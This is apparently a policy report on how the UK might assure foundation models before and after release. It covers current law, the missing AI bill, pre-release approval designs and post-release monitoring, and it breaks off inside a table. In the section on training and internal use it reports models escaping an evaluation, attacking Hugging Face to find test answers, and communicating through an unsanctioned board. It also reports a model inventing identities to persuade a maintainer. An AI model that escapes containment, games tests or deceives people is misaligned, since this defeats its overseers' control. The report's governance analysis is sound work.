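# Assuring foundation models before and after release: the options for UK regulation

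## What foundation models are, and what UK rules require of them now

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can do many tasks and serves as the base for other products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. The public doesn't know many others by name, because companies such as banks and software firms offer them under their own brands. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021 to mark a change in how people build AI. Before then, companies usually trained a separate model for each task, such as filtering spam or translating contracts, on data specific to that task. Now a small number of developers train very large models at great expense, and thousands of other firms adapt them.

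Foundation models are trained on enormous collections of text, computer code and often images. A language model's basic task in training is to predict what comes next in a passage. After each attempt, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of chemistry without being taught each subject separately. Further training steers it towards following instructions and refusing certain requests.

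Foundation models are hard to regulate because they have no fixed list of uses. A product with a known use, such as a kettle, can be tested for that use. The developer of a foundation model cannot list everything people will do with it, and sometimes learns what it can do only after people have done it. This uncertainty is greatest for frontier models, which are among the most capable foundation models of their time.

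### From developer to user

Take an invented but ordinary case: a GP in Leeds whose software listens to each consultation and drafts the notes.

The chain begins with a developer, which trains the model on specialised chips in large data centres. This stage nearly always happens abroad. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told MPs in July 2026 that the United States has 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features on the table". His evidence, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), also made clear that the government is not trying to spend large sums of public money on its own frontier language model. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's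 *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

A cloud host then runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. A product maker, perhaps a small company in London, buys that access. Its software sends the recorded conversation to the host and gets text back, so the company never holds a copy of the model. The company adds its own instructions, a template for medical notes and some filters, and sells the result to surgeries, where the GP uses it. The patient never uses the software but is the one harmed if the note records the wrong dose.

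The developer trains the model, and a deployer uses it in a product or service. The London company is a deployer, and so is the surgery, because it uses the model in caring for patients.

A change at any of these links can alter how the finished product behaves. If the developer swaps in a newer version overnight, the notes may come out differently even though the London company has changed nothing. The company can also alter the notes by rewording its instructions. Knowledge is spread across the links too. The developer knows how it trained the model, the company knows what the product is for, and the surgery is the most likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

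Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The London company could run such a model on its own machines, without the cloud host. Narayan described the attraction to MPs by pointing to the older open-source software movement, which let a child with a cheap Raspberry Pi computer build useful programs without paying for a licence. But the developer gives up control of the model, because nobody can recall every copy that other people have saved.

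### The vocabulary of checking

A pre-market check is an assessment made before a model or product reaches its users. For example, carmakers must put a new car design through type approval before selling it. Type approval is also an approval gate, which means the maker may not proceed until a regulator accepts its evidence. Not every pre-market check is a gate, because a developer can release a model despite poor test results if no law prevents it.

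Post-market monitoring means collecting and acting on evidence about a model or product once it is in use. For example, a carmaker might recall cars after garages repeatedly report the same brake fault. For AI systems, the evidence includes incidents, in which a system caused harm or a serious breach, and near misses, in which it could have done so but did not. An AI system breaking into a hospital's records is an incident, while a failed attempt is a near miss.

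Assurance is the broadest of these terms. It covers measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted, whether by its maker or an outsider. A house surveyor does something similar when they measure damp, judge how bad it is and tell the buyer. Certification is narrower. It attests that a person, process or product meets a stated standard, as the Kitemark on a smoke alarm does. Accreditation attests that the body doing the checking is competent. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses laboratories and certifiers so that buyers do not have to check them.

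A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of offshore oil platforms have to write them. The operator is responsible for making the argument, and a regulator can ask to see it again when the platform changes.

### Five outcomes

Checks are worth having only for their effects, so we assess every tool against five regulatory outcomes, meaning the results that regulation is meant to secure.

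1. Preventing severe harm before anyone is exposed. Severe harm means, roughly, deaths or the loss of services that many people depend on. Exposure can begin well before a product launch. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) from American labs had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Some agents have broken out of test environments, so a check timed to the launch date can come too late.
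2. Finding and correcting harm in use. This is partly a matter of knowing that a model was involved. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the prime minister could say only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools, while investigators were still at work.
3. Making someone answerable. If the GP's notes record the wrong dose, the surgery can blame the software, the London company can blame the model, and the developer can reply that it never sold a medical product. Someone has to carry the duty to put things right and to pay.
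4. Informing regulators and the public. They need to know about incidents and near misses, and also what the tests found. A regulator cannot act on a result that stays in the developer's files.
5. Keeping useful models available. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told ministers in July 2026 that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. A British rule could add to such delays, or give a developer a reason to launch elsewhere first. The cost is easy to overlook, because nobody files an incident report about a diagnosis that a missing tool would have caught.

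Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026, has a similar list of four "guardrails" for international agreement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026): humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. Unlike the five outcomes used here, Burnham's list leaves out who pays for harm and whether Britain can get the newest models. It also treats independent checking as an end in itself, whereas we judge it here by what it does for the five outcomes.

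### The law in December 2026

The UK has no statute for AI models and no single AI regulator. According to *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, by the law firm CMS, an AI product is instead subject to the general laws that already governed whatever it does, and each regulator enforces its own laws.

In the Leeds surgery, data protection law governs what happens to the recording of the patient, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. If the London company intends its software for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also apply, and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, enforces them. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 and the law of negligence may make the company liable for defects. The cloud host has security duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. If a bank used the same model in its lending software,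 the relevant regulators would be the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. For a social media service, the regulator would be Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act 2023.

Fewer laws apply towards the top of the supply chain, where developers build the models. Data protection law can apply to a developer that trains on personal data. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the ICO set out its position in December 2024 on who counts as the "controller", the party legally responsible for the data, at each link in the chain. Competition law also applies to developers. The Competition and Markets Authority began a review of AI models in May 2023, as RPC's *UK AI regulation* records, and later proposed principles for the market in them. Neither regulator is responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

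Narayan has made a stronger claim about copyright, telling an audience at the Labour conference in autumn 2026 that it is currently illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position". Training on material without a licence can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the copyright owner, not a ban on development. Such claims are also harder to bring when the training may have happened abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image-generating model, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

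Parliament has passed some rules aimed at AI, mostly about particular uses. An amendment that took effect in February 2026 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) notes that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also has AI provisions. As a bill, it proposed to outlaw programs made to generate indecent images of children. These laws deal with tools built for abuse and the people who misuse them. No UK statute requires the Californian developer to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities, to show anyone the results before release, or to report an AI incident as such. The developer may have to tell the ICO if personal data leaks, but it has no equivalent duty if the model helps someone plan an attack.

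The public body that knows most about these models cannot fill the gap. The government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. AISI is not a regulator and works by agreement with the companies. It has no legal power to demand a model, make a developer disclose an incident or stop a release. A peer pressed this point in a House of Lords debate in July 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the minister defended the government's approach without disputing the point. Burnham's statement of 30 November also relied on voluntary cooperation. The prime minister "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help.

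Ministers defend the arrangement by arguing that AI is too varied for one rulebook. The minister in that July debate contrasted drug discovery with helping teachers in classrooms, and argued for rules fitted to each setting. Narayan had made a similar argument in a written answer in January, carried in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. That is reasonable for the GP's software, but much less convincing for a danger that lies in the model itself and appears in every product built on it, because each regulator sees only part of the danger. CMS, which advises companies rather than campaigning for new law, gives the UK a "medium" risk rating because regulators may be inconsistent in how and when they enforce.

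### The bill that never came

This pattern dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper on AI. The paper set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators were to apply these principles without any new statutory duty. The government decided against a single regulator and a general AI law because it thought they would hold back innovation and respond too slowly to changes in the technology.

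Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). Within weeks of Labour's victory, the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". That November, Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said the law would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding. Companies would have had to let AISI test their most powerful models before launch.

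No bill followed. Ministers delayed it more than once, amid press reports that they did not want to fall out of step with the Trump administration, and by mid-2025 they were discussing a wider bill that would also cover copyright. The government had still not made formal proposals for the most powerful models when CMS updated its guide in spring 2026. Asked for a timetable in January, Narayan said the government does not speculate about future legislation. Stephenson Harwood thought a limited law on advanced models might arrive in late 2026. By March, however, the Financial Times was reporting that an AI bill looked unlikely in the next King's Speech. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) relayed that report to its clients, adding that the UK was "still in testing mode".

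As the Financial Times had predicted, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), delivered on 13 May, contained no AI bill among the 37 bills that Osborne Clarke counted, so the Starmer government's plan for compulsory testing lapsed. The closest was a Regulating for Growth Bill, whose stated purpose is to reduce unnecessary regulation and which would let businesses try out new products in "sandboxes", trials supervised by a regulator. Backbenchers have proposed AI legislation themselves. Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill for a central AI authority in November 2023, and the Lords debated an AI Regulation Bill again on 4 June 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records that the government replied by pointing to the growth bill and to regulation at the point of use.

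Burnham then broke up the department that would have written the law. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the change on 21 July as a merger of the science department into the business department, but the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) shows that the work was split more widely. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and online safety went to the culture department. AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI taskforce. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but gave it no new legal powers.

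The Burnham government's plans are unclear. At the Labour conference in late September, Narayan, by then attending cabinet, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had tabled a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill was not yet law at the end of November. In early December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October clause, unless ministers see a power to inspect as quite different from an AI law.

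There are five main answers to the question of what, if anything, should replace the present arrangement. Some people want the most powerful models to need approval before release, because some harms cannot be undone. Others would concentrate on monitoring after release, because they think real use reveals problems that laboratory tests cannot. A third option is a continuing legal duty to show safety, which would make developers keep a safety case up to date for as long as a model is in use. A fourth is independent auditing and certification, in which accredited outsiders would check developers' claims, much as accountants check a company's books. The fifth, which Reynolds was defending, is voluntary testing and international agreement. Reynolds worried about acting alone, and supporters of this option argue that a middle-sized country learns more about foreign models, and keeps better access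 to them, by cooperating with their makers than by trying to compel them.

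## The case for approval before release

In Britain today, if a foundation model is dangerous, a regulator, a court or a victim has to show this after its release. An approval requirement would make the developer present the case that the model is safe before releasing it.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Suppose a new model might give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and the tests so far are unclear. Under present rules, the launch can go ahead and the public bears the risk. If release required approval, the doubt would delay the launch, giving the developer a commercial reason to resolve it. The developer is also best placed to do so, because it holds the model and the training records and employs the people who understand them. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London,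 examined what AI regulators could learn from American medical regulation. It counts this burden of proof among the features that reduce risk there.

Some harms are also permanent. At the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked developers to open their models to independent testers before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). That is literally true of open-weight models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot take back a weapon design that a user has already saved.

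A less obvious argument concerns information. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before a later activity, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether that activity may go ahead. Many rules have only one of these two parts. A firm may have to test and report without needing consent, or may need a licence that does not depend on any experiment.

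Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, argue that testing and a regulator's power to veto a release strengthen each other. A regulator that must decide whether to approve a product needs particular results, so it has reason to specify how firms test and to check that they did it properly. The firm has reason to comply because it wants approval. It will probably test more than it would have chosen to, since the regulator's standard for release is likely to be higher than its own. A firm with its next product already in development has a further reason to be candid, because it will soon need approval from the same officials again. This incentive should be strong in AI, where the leading developers release new models every few months.

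AISI has no such power over developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. Developers can also limit what outsiders learn. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) recounts telling the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for the redactions, but a regulator with a veto could insist on seeing the unredacted evidence and decide for itself how much the public should see.

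### The American model

Most proposals to require approval before release borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Its top category, Class III, includes devices whose failure could kill, such as implanted defibrillators, and can also include software. For example, a program that decides when a defibrillator should shock its owner's heart would reach patients in roughly five steps.

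1. Concept. The company settles what the program is for and which risk class it belongs to. It can ask the FDA early on what evidence the agency will want.
2. Laboratory work. Engineers build a prototype and run it on recorded heartbeats, looking for missed emergencies and needless shocks.
3. Trials. The company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a device this risky on people. It agrees a protocol with the agency and follows it.
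4. Review. The company submits its evidence. FDA staff examine it, sometimes with advice from an outside panel, and can approve the device, refuse it or ask for more.
5. Monitoring. Once the device is on sale, the company must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The FDA can inspect the company's records, and significant changes to the device need fresh approval.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts for its study, proposed comparable measures for foundation models at most of these steps. Developers would tell regulators about large training runs before starting them. They would also document the model and its data, including an evaluation of what the model can do and a risk assessment. Outside auditors would then examine the model, and regulators would consider testing it in a sandbox under real-world conditions. The model would then have to pass an approval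 gate. The institute put the gate at the model because that is the most obvious point from which risks can spread. It wanted a second gate for high-risk products, so the Leeds surgery's software might need approval even if the underlying model already had it. After release, developers and deployers would disclose incidents and near misses, and companies hosting a harmful model would share the duty to restrict or withdraw it.

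The institute's proposal matches the FDA's process least closely at the trial stage. An American device company needs permission before it experiments on people, whereas the institute asked only for notice before training. Approval criteria are also harder to set for a foundation model than for a heart program, which has one job and so lets the FDA define success. Without such criteria, a regulator would have no firm basis for refusing approval. The institute acknowledged that defining them would take significant work, which it left to each country.

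### What a gate needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell give six conditions to explain why approval works for medicine. The regulator can identify what it regulates, which for drugs is the molecule, and the firms involved. It has methods for measuring the risks, can confirm that a test has taken place, and would notice if someone developed or sold a product in secret. Finally, the industry has few enough firms to be manageable, and doctors and other professionals help to enforce the rules. Carpenter and Ezell do not advocate requiring approval for AI, and they take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicine.

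Frontier AI meets some of these conditions well. Only a few well-known companies can afford to train the largest models. But the product is much harder to define. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can update a model overnight, and even an unchanged model becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to the internet and lets it act. Carpenter and Ezell list this difficulty among the areas where approval regulation fits AI poorly, along with the number of parties involved in making and using a model and risks that may spread from one place to another.

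Another worry is uncertainty so deep that nobody can put probabilities on the harms. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have standard ways to measure it, and a trial can include enough patients to produce meaningful statistics. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for a model that might help to design a pathogen. Approval before release can therefore be only as good as the tests it depends on, and the reliability of those tests is disputed.

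AI tests are also easier to hide than drug trials, which involve hospitals and ethics committees, so people outside the company know about them. An AI developer can test a model in private a hundred times and submit the most favourable result. For approval before release to work, developers would need to register important tests before running them, so that the regulator could tell if a result was missing.

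*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a more detailed design, inspired mainly by the way American regulators certify new types of aircraft. The scheme covers any model whose planned training would use more than a set amount of computation. The developer must get authorisation before training starts. Its application must include details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof that agreed safety and security measures are in place. While the regulator monitors the training, it and the developer draw up a "certification basis", a list of specific requirements with at least one planned experiment for each. When training ends, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results. A successful model receives a deployment card setting out the conditions under which the developer may release it and the precautions that must continue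 afterwards.

The certification basis answers, at least in form, the question that the Ada Lovelace Institute left open, but it is hard to fill in. An aircraft certifier can specify the load that a wing must bear, but it is much less clear how to write a complete list of requirements for a model that people will use for thousands of purposes, or how to design experiments that show whether the model meets each one. *Certified Safe* lists both problems among the main challenges for its scheme, and treats better evaluation methods as urgent groundwork for any later approval requirement. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how far testing has improved since 2024.

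### Calls for a British gate

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject, calling for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms come to light, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised AISI's technical ability but said it was disconnected from regulatory action, so that finding a risk does not lead to preventing it. In practice, a power to set conditions could come close to the approval gate of 2023, since a developer that cannot meet a condition cannot release.

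The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion four months later. It identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, six of which directly concern approval before release: no statutory power to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, too little control over training and internal use, no proof of safety before release, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The other four are the lack of defined thresholds for acceptable risk, mandatory incident reporting, adequate routes to compensation, and proper protection for whistleblowers. The committee made recommendations on each gap, including on evidence of safety before release and the power to stop deployment. It argued that Britain may need five approaches together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an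 international convention.

The committee's list is useful partly because it shows how the items depend on one another. Evidence gathered before release is of little use if the regulator has no power to act on it. A power to halt deployment is hard to use fairly until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable, which may be why the committee put missing definitions first.

Metreweli, an unusual supporter of the idea, spoke in favour of it in December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wanted independent evaluation, including of open-weight models, to become an established requirement, and compared it with safety assessment in aviation and medicines. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) notes that she addressed developers from Silicon Valley to Shanghai. Her speech is good evidence that the security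 services think testing should come before release, but weaker evidence for a veto, because a developer could let testers examine its model and then ignore what they found.

Ministers have sent mixed signals. According to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*, Narayan said the government would consider requiring tests before deployment if existing mechanisms failed. The day after Metreweli spoke, Reynolds warned about losing access to the newest models.

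### How a UK gate could work

Parliament would first have to decide which models need approval. The amount of computation used in training is a convenient threshold because a regulator can estimate it before the model exists, but *Certified Safe* admits that this threshold may cover safe models. It can also miss a smaller model that better training methods have made dangerous. A sensible law would add a second threshold based on ability, covering any model that matches an already regulated one at, say, finding flaws in software. Both thresholds would soon be out of date, so the regulator would need authority to revise them without a new Act.

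An approval regime would also need staff who understand the subject. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that many existing regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI. One option is to create a small new regulator for the most capable models and keep AISI as a separate body that tests models for it, so that the people who measure the risk are not the ones who decide whether to accept it.

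A developer planning to offer a covered model in Britain would first notify the regulator, well before launch and ideally when training began. The developer would describe the abilities it expected the model to have and how it planned to keep the model contained until launch. The regulator could then arrange for testers with the right skills and ask for updated estimates of the model's abilities at intervals during training.

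The developer would then prepare an evidence file. For each requirement, the developer would state its claim, describe the test and give all the results, including failures. If the requirement was that the model must not help a novice make a nerve agent, the file might compare how far novices got with and without the model. The file would also describe the developer's security, because anyone who stole the model would probably switch off its safeguards.

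Outside testers would check the developer's most important claims and look for problems it had missed. The regulator should choose the testers, and developers should fund them through a compulsory fee, so that no tester depends on pleasing the company whose model they test. The testers would need to test the model both with and without its safeguards, because comparing the results shows how much safety depends on the safeguards working.

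The regulator would then approve the model, approve it with conditions or refuse it, and give reasons that the developer could challenge before a tribunal. It would probably impose conditions more often than it refused approval. It might let the public use a model for ordinary work but restrict its hacking abilities to vetted security firms, or approve a hosted version but forbid the release of its weights. Such conditions would fit Burnham's aim, as Byrne records it, of concentrating powerful models in the hands of good actors.

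Approval would soon lose its meaning if the developer could then change the model at will, but requiring a full review of every update would delay repairs. Medical regulators address this problem with change control plans. In the United States, the maker of an AI device can include a plan with its original application, setting out the changes it expects to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes within it need no new application. Britain's MHRA agreed common principles for such plans with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023.

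A plan for a foundation model might allow the developer to fix faults, strengthen refusals or make the model cheaper to run, provided that the developer repeats a fixed set of tests and the scores for dangerous abilities stay within an agreed limit. The developer would need fresh approval for giving the model control of a user's computer, removing a safeguard, or further training that pushed a dangerous score over the limit. It could release urgent security repairs at once and report them afterwards. The weak point is that a small change in training sometimes has unplanned effects, so the repeated tests have to cover more than the ability the developer meant to change.

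### A veto, a deadline or a notice

Some pre-release rules are weaker than approval. If outside testers discovered, three weeks into a review, that a new model could break into a type of server that many hospitals use, a regulator with a veto could keep the model off the British market until the developer had dealt with the problem. Under a timed review without a veto, the developer would have to submit the model and wait for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, but could then launch it whatever the testers had found. Most developers would surely fix a flaw this serious, if only because the regulator could publish it, but the decision would remain theirs. Under a notice rule, the regulator would know the launch date and perhaps the developer's own test results, but its testers might never have had access to the model, in which case nobody would have found the flaw.

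Two American executive orders are examples of the weaker forms. The first, issued in 2023 and since revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government but not to get its approval. A more recent order provides for a "voluntary" government preview of some models before any other trusted partner sees them, and the threshold for which models count is classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats this as a sign that decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security. Such a preview may inform officials very well, but it does much less for the public or for regulators in other countries.

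Deadlines also affect the strength of a veto. When Congress first gave the FDA power over the safety of new drugs, in 1938, the agency had only 60 days to refuse one. A 1962 law extended this to 180 days, as *Certified Safe* recounts. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a short deadline most helps applicants with complicated files and busy reviewers. If there is no deadline, a cautious regulator can block a product by never deciding. Six months would be a long time in AI, since a developer might have a successor ready before the review was over. A UK law could set a shorter period and pause it whenever the developer failed to supply evidence.

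A timed review secures much of the information with less delay than an approval requirement, and it would be easier to reconcile with ministers' fear of losing access. But it fails when the company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe, which is the case the Commons committee raised. The UK could make a timed review the normal procedure and allow refusal only for a short list of severe harms, such as substantial help with biological weapons.

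Even a full UK veto would not stop a criminal abroad from using a model against a British hospital unless the developer changed the model everywhere or other countries refused it too. The comparison with medicines tends to hide this limit. A drug harms the people who take it, so keeping it out of British pharmacies protects British patients. A UK approval process could still prevent accidents in British products and misuse by people using British services, and it could give hospitals warning of coming threats.

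### Training, internal use or release

Several incidents in 2026 raised doubts about whether launch is the right point at which to require approval. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cyber-security evaluation. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test system, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, looking for the test's answers. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote in a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) that the models had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

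Two other cases involved outside testers. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes a test by AISI in which a model researched a software project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one of them to accept its code. The attempt failed and AISI identified no real-world harm. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off some of the developer's safeguards to measure the model's full abilities, so the test is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. In August, Meta reported that a set-up mistake in a test by the security firm Irregular had given one of Meta's models access to the internet, where it exploited a vulnerability.

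None of these incidents depended on a product launch, and the tests required for approval can put outsiders at risk. This is a drawback of the proposal, and more testing by more organisations would increase the risk. Any approval law would need containment rules for testers as well as developers.

If a regulator had inspected the arrangements at an earlier approval stage, it might well have caught the faulty set-up in Meta's case. It would have been less likely to catch the flaw in OpenAI's, which was unknown and would not have appeared in any file. Monitoring during the test, with a quick way to stop it, would probably have helped more there. OpenAI paused some training in August, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In November the company said it now requires a review before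 a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews act as approval stages, but no law requires them, so the company can drop them at any time.

Internal use deserves particular attention because developers now use models to help build their successors. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AISI thought AI capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". A model used this way may have large effects even if no customer ever uses it, so *Certified Safe* recommends regulating from early development onwards. It ranks unapproved internal use among the main ways a firm could evade the scheme.

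Britain can't easily require approval before training or internal use, since most of both happens in other countries. It could instead require a developer seeking approval to sell in the UK to show in its evidence file how it had contained the model during training, who had used it internally and what had gone wrong. The regulator could refuse an application that left these questions unanswered. This review would come after the danger had begun, but a developer that expected it would have a reason to keep better control from the start. The strength of that reason would depend on how much the developer wanted to sell in Britain.

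### One model with a thousand uses

A regulator can test a foundation model without knowing every use of it. It can test whether the model can carry out a cyber-attack unaided, for example, or whether its safeguards withstand a determined user. The FDA judges a device against a stated purpose, and critics go too far when they conclude that a regulator would have nothing to test a foundation model against because it has no single purpose. Tests for a particular job, such as whether the software records the right dose, belong at the second gate that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed for high-risk products.

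This reply works for dangers that somebody has already thought of, but not for abilities that nobody predicted or harms that build up because thousands of firms rely on the same model. The institute acknowledged in 2023 that the FDA's approach might not fully cover such risks, and that regulators might need stronger monitoring after release to compensate. Approval before release is therefore easiest to defend as a check for a few severe, well-described harms. An approval becomes less meaningful as regulators use it to certify that a model is safe in general.

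The regulator may also come to see things as the industry does. A few companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, and officials who learn from those companies may later want jobs there. Onwurah's letter gives an example from British AI policy, which is a small field. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA is not a regulator, but an approval body would recruit from the same field and could do far more valuable favours for companies.

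The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested compulsory fees, independent experts from universities and government, and a formal role for people affected by AI. It also wanted funding on the scale of other safety regulators. In 2023 it put the Office for Nuclear Regulation's funding at around £90 million a year, with some 700 staff, and the Civil Aviation Authority's at £140 million, with more than 1,000. AISI now receives £80 million. Business Quarter reports that Metreweli contrasted this with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year, but a tester doesn't have to match most of that spending. Compared with the nuclear regulator, AISI looks fairly well funded for a start. Publishing the reasons for decisions and limiting moves between the regulator and industry would do more than money alone to stop the two from growing too close, though a strict ban on such moves could leave the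 regulator without enough experts.

The cost of approval could also protect the largest developers from competition. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost comes from the experiments a firm must run before the regulator decides, not from the decision itself. A company with thousands of engineers can absorb that cost more easily than a start-up. Supporters of approval reply that a high threshold would exempt start-ups, because anyone able to train a frontier model is already spending hundreds of millions of pounds. The Ada Lovelace Institute also suggested lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users. That makes sense for ordinary products but not for the worst dangers, since a small firm can release an open-weight model that anyone can download. Testing for those models has to depend on what the model can do, and the state may have to pay for part of it if it wants small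 developers to survive.

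## The case for monitoring after release

Tests for approval before release can check a foundation model only for dangers that somebody has already described. Supporters of monitoring would do most of the assurance work after release, because they doubt that developers or regulators can foresee what will happen once millions of people use the model.

New uses for a model keep appearing after launch. The Leeds surgery might start using its notes to decide which patients to call back first, a use that neither the London company nor the model's developer planned. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that connecting a model to other tools can extend what it does in unpredictable ways.

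Harm also depends on context. A model that confuses milligrams with micrograms could kill a patient on a children's ward, but the same mistake would be harmless in a quiz. Some harms appear only when many organisations use the same system. If most large employers screen CVs with the same few systems, and one of those systems unfairly marks a candidate down, every employer using it may reject that candidate, even though each employer's own checks looked acceptable.

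The other argument is that tests before release can be too small to reveal rare errors. Suppose the GP's software records a dangerously wrong dose once in every 100,000 consultations, and the company tests it on recordings of 10,000. The chance that the test contains no such error is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%, so the software will probably pass. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 consultations without an error. If 2,000 surgeries each used the software for 100 consultations a day, they would reach that number in a day and a half. The software would also make about two dangerous errors a day, which monitoring could catch if somebody noticed and reported them.

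Monitoring can also cover models that are already in use, and it doesn't delay new ones. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. Britain has no approval requirement for models, so adding one could well raise the UK figure.

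Experience in other industries suggests that monitoring can work under certain conditions. Stein and colleagues report that accident investigation boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action. A regulator should therefore expect little benefit from collecting reports unless it acts on them.

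### Six tools

Since 16 June 2025, makers of medical devices in England, Scotland and Wales have had to follow new rules on monitoring their products in use, as BSI's *Great Britain’s Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force* explains. The table uses these rules to give an example of a legal deadline for each tool. "Maker" means the device's manufacturer, which would be the London company if its software counted as a medical device. The regulator is the MHRA, acting for the Secretary of State. No equivalent duties apply to a general-purpose model as such.

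| Tool | Who holds the evidence | Who must tell whom | Deadline for medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Host and product maker; the developer too if it hosts its own model | Maker gives its monitoring plan to the regulator on request | 3 working days |
| Incident and near-miss reports | The deployer sees the harm; the maker or developer may be able to trace the cause | Maker to regulator | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity |
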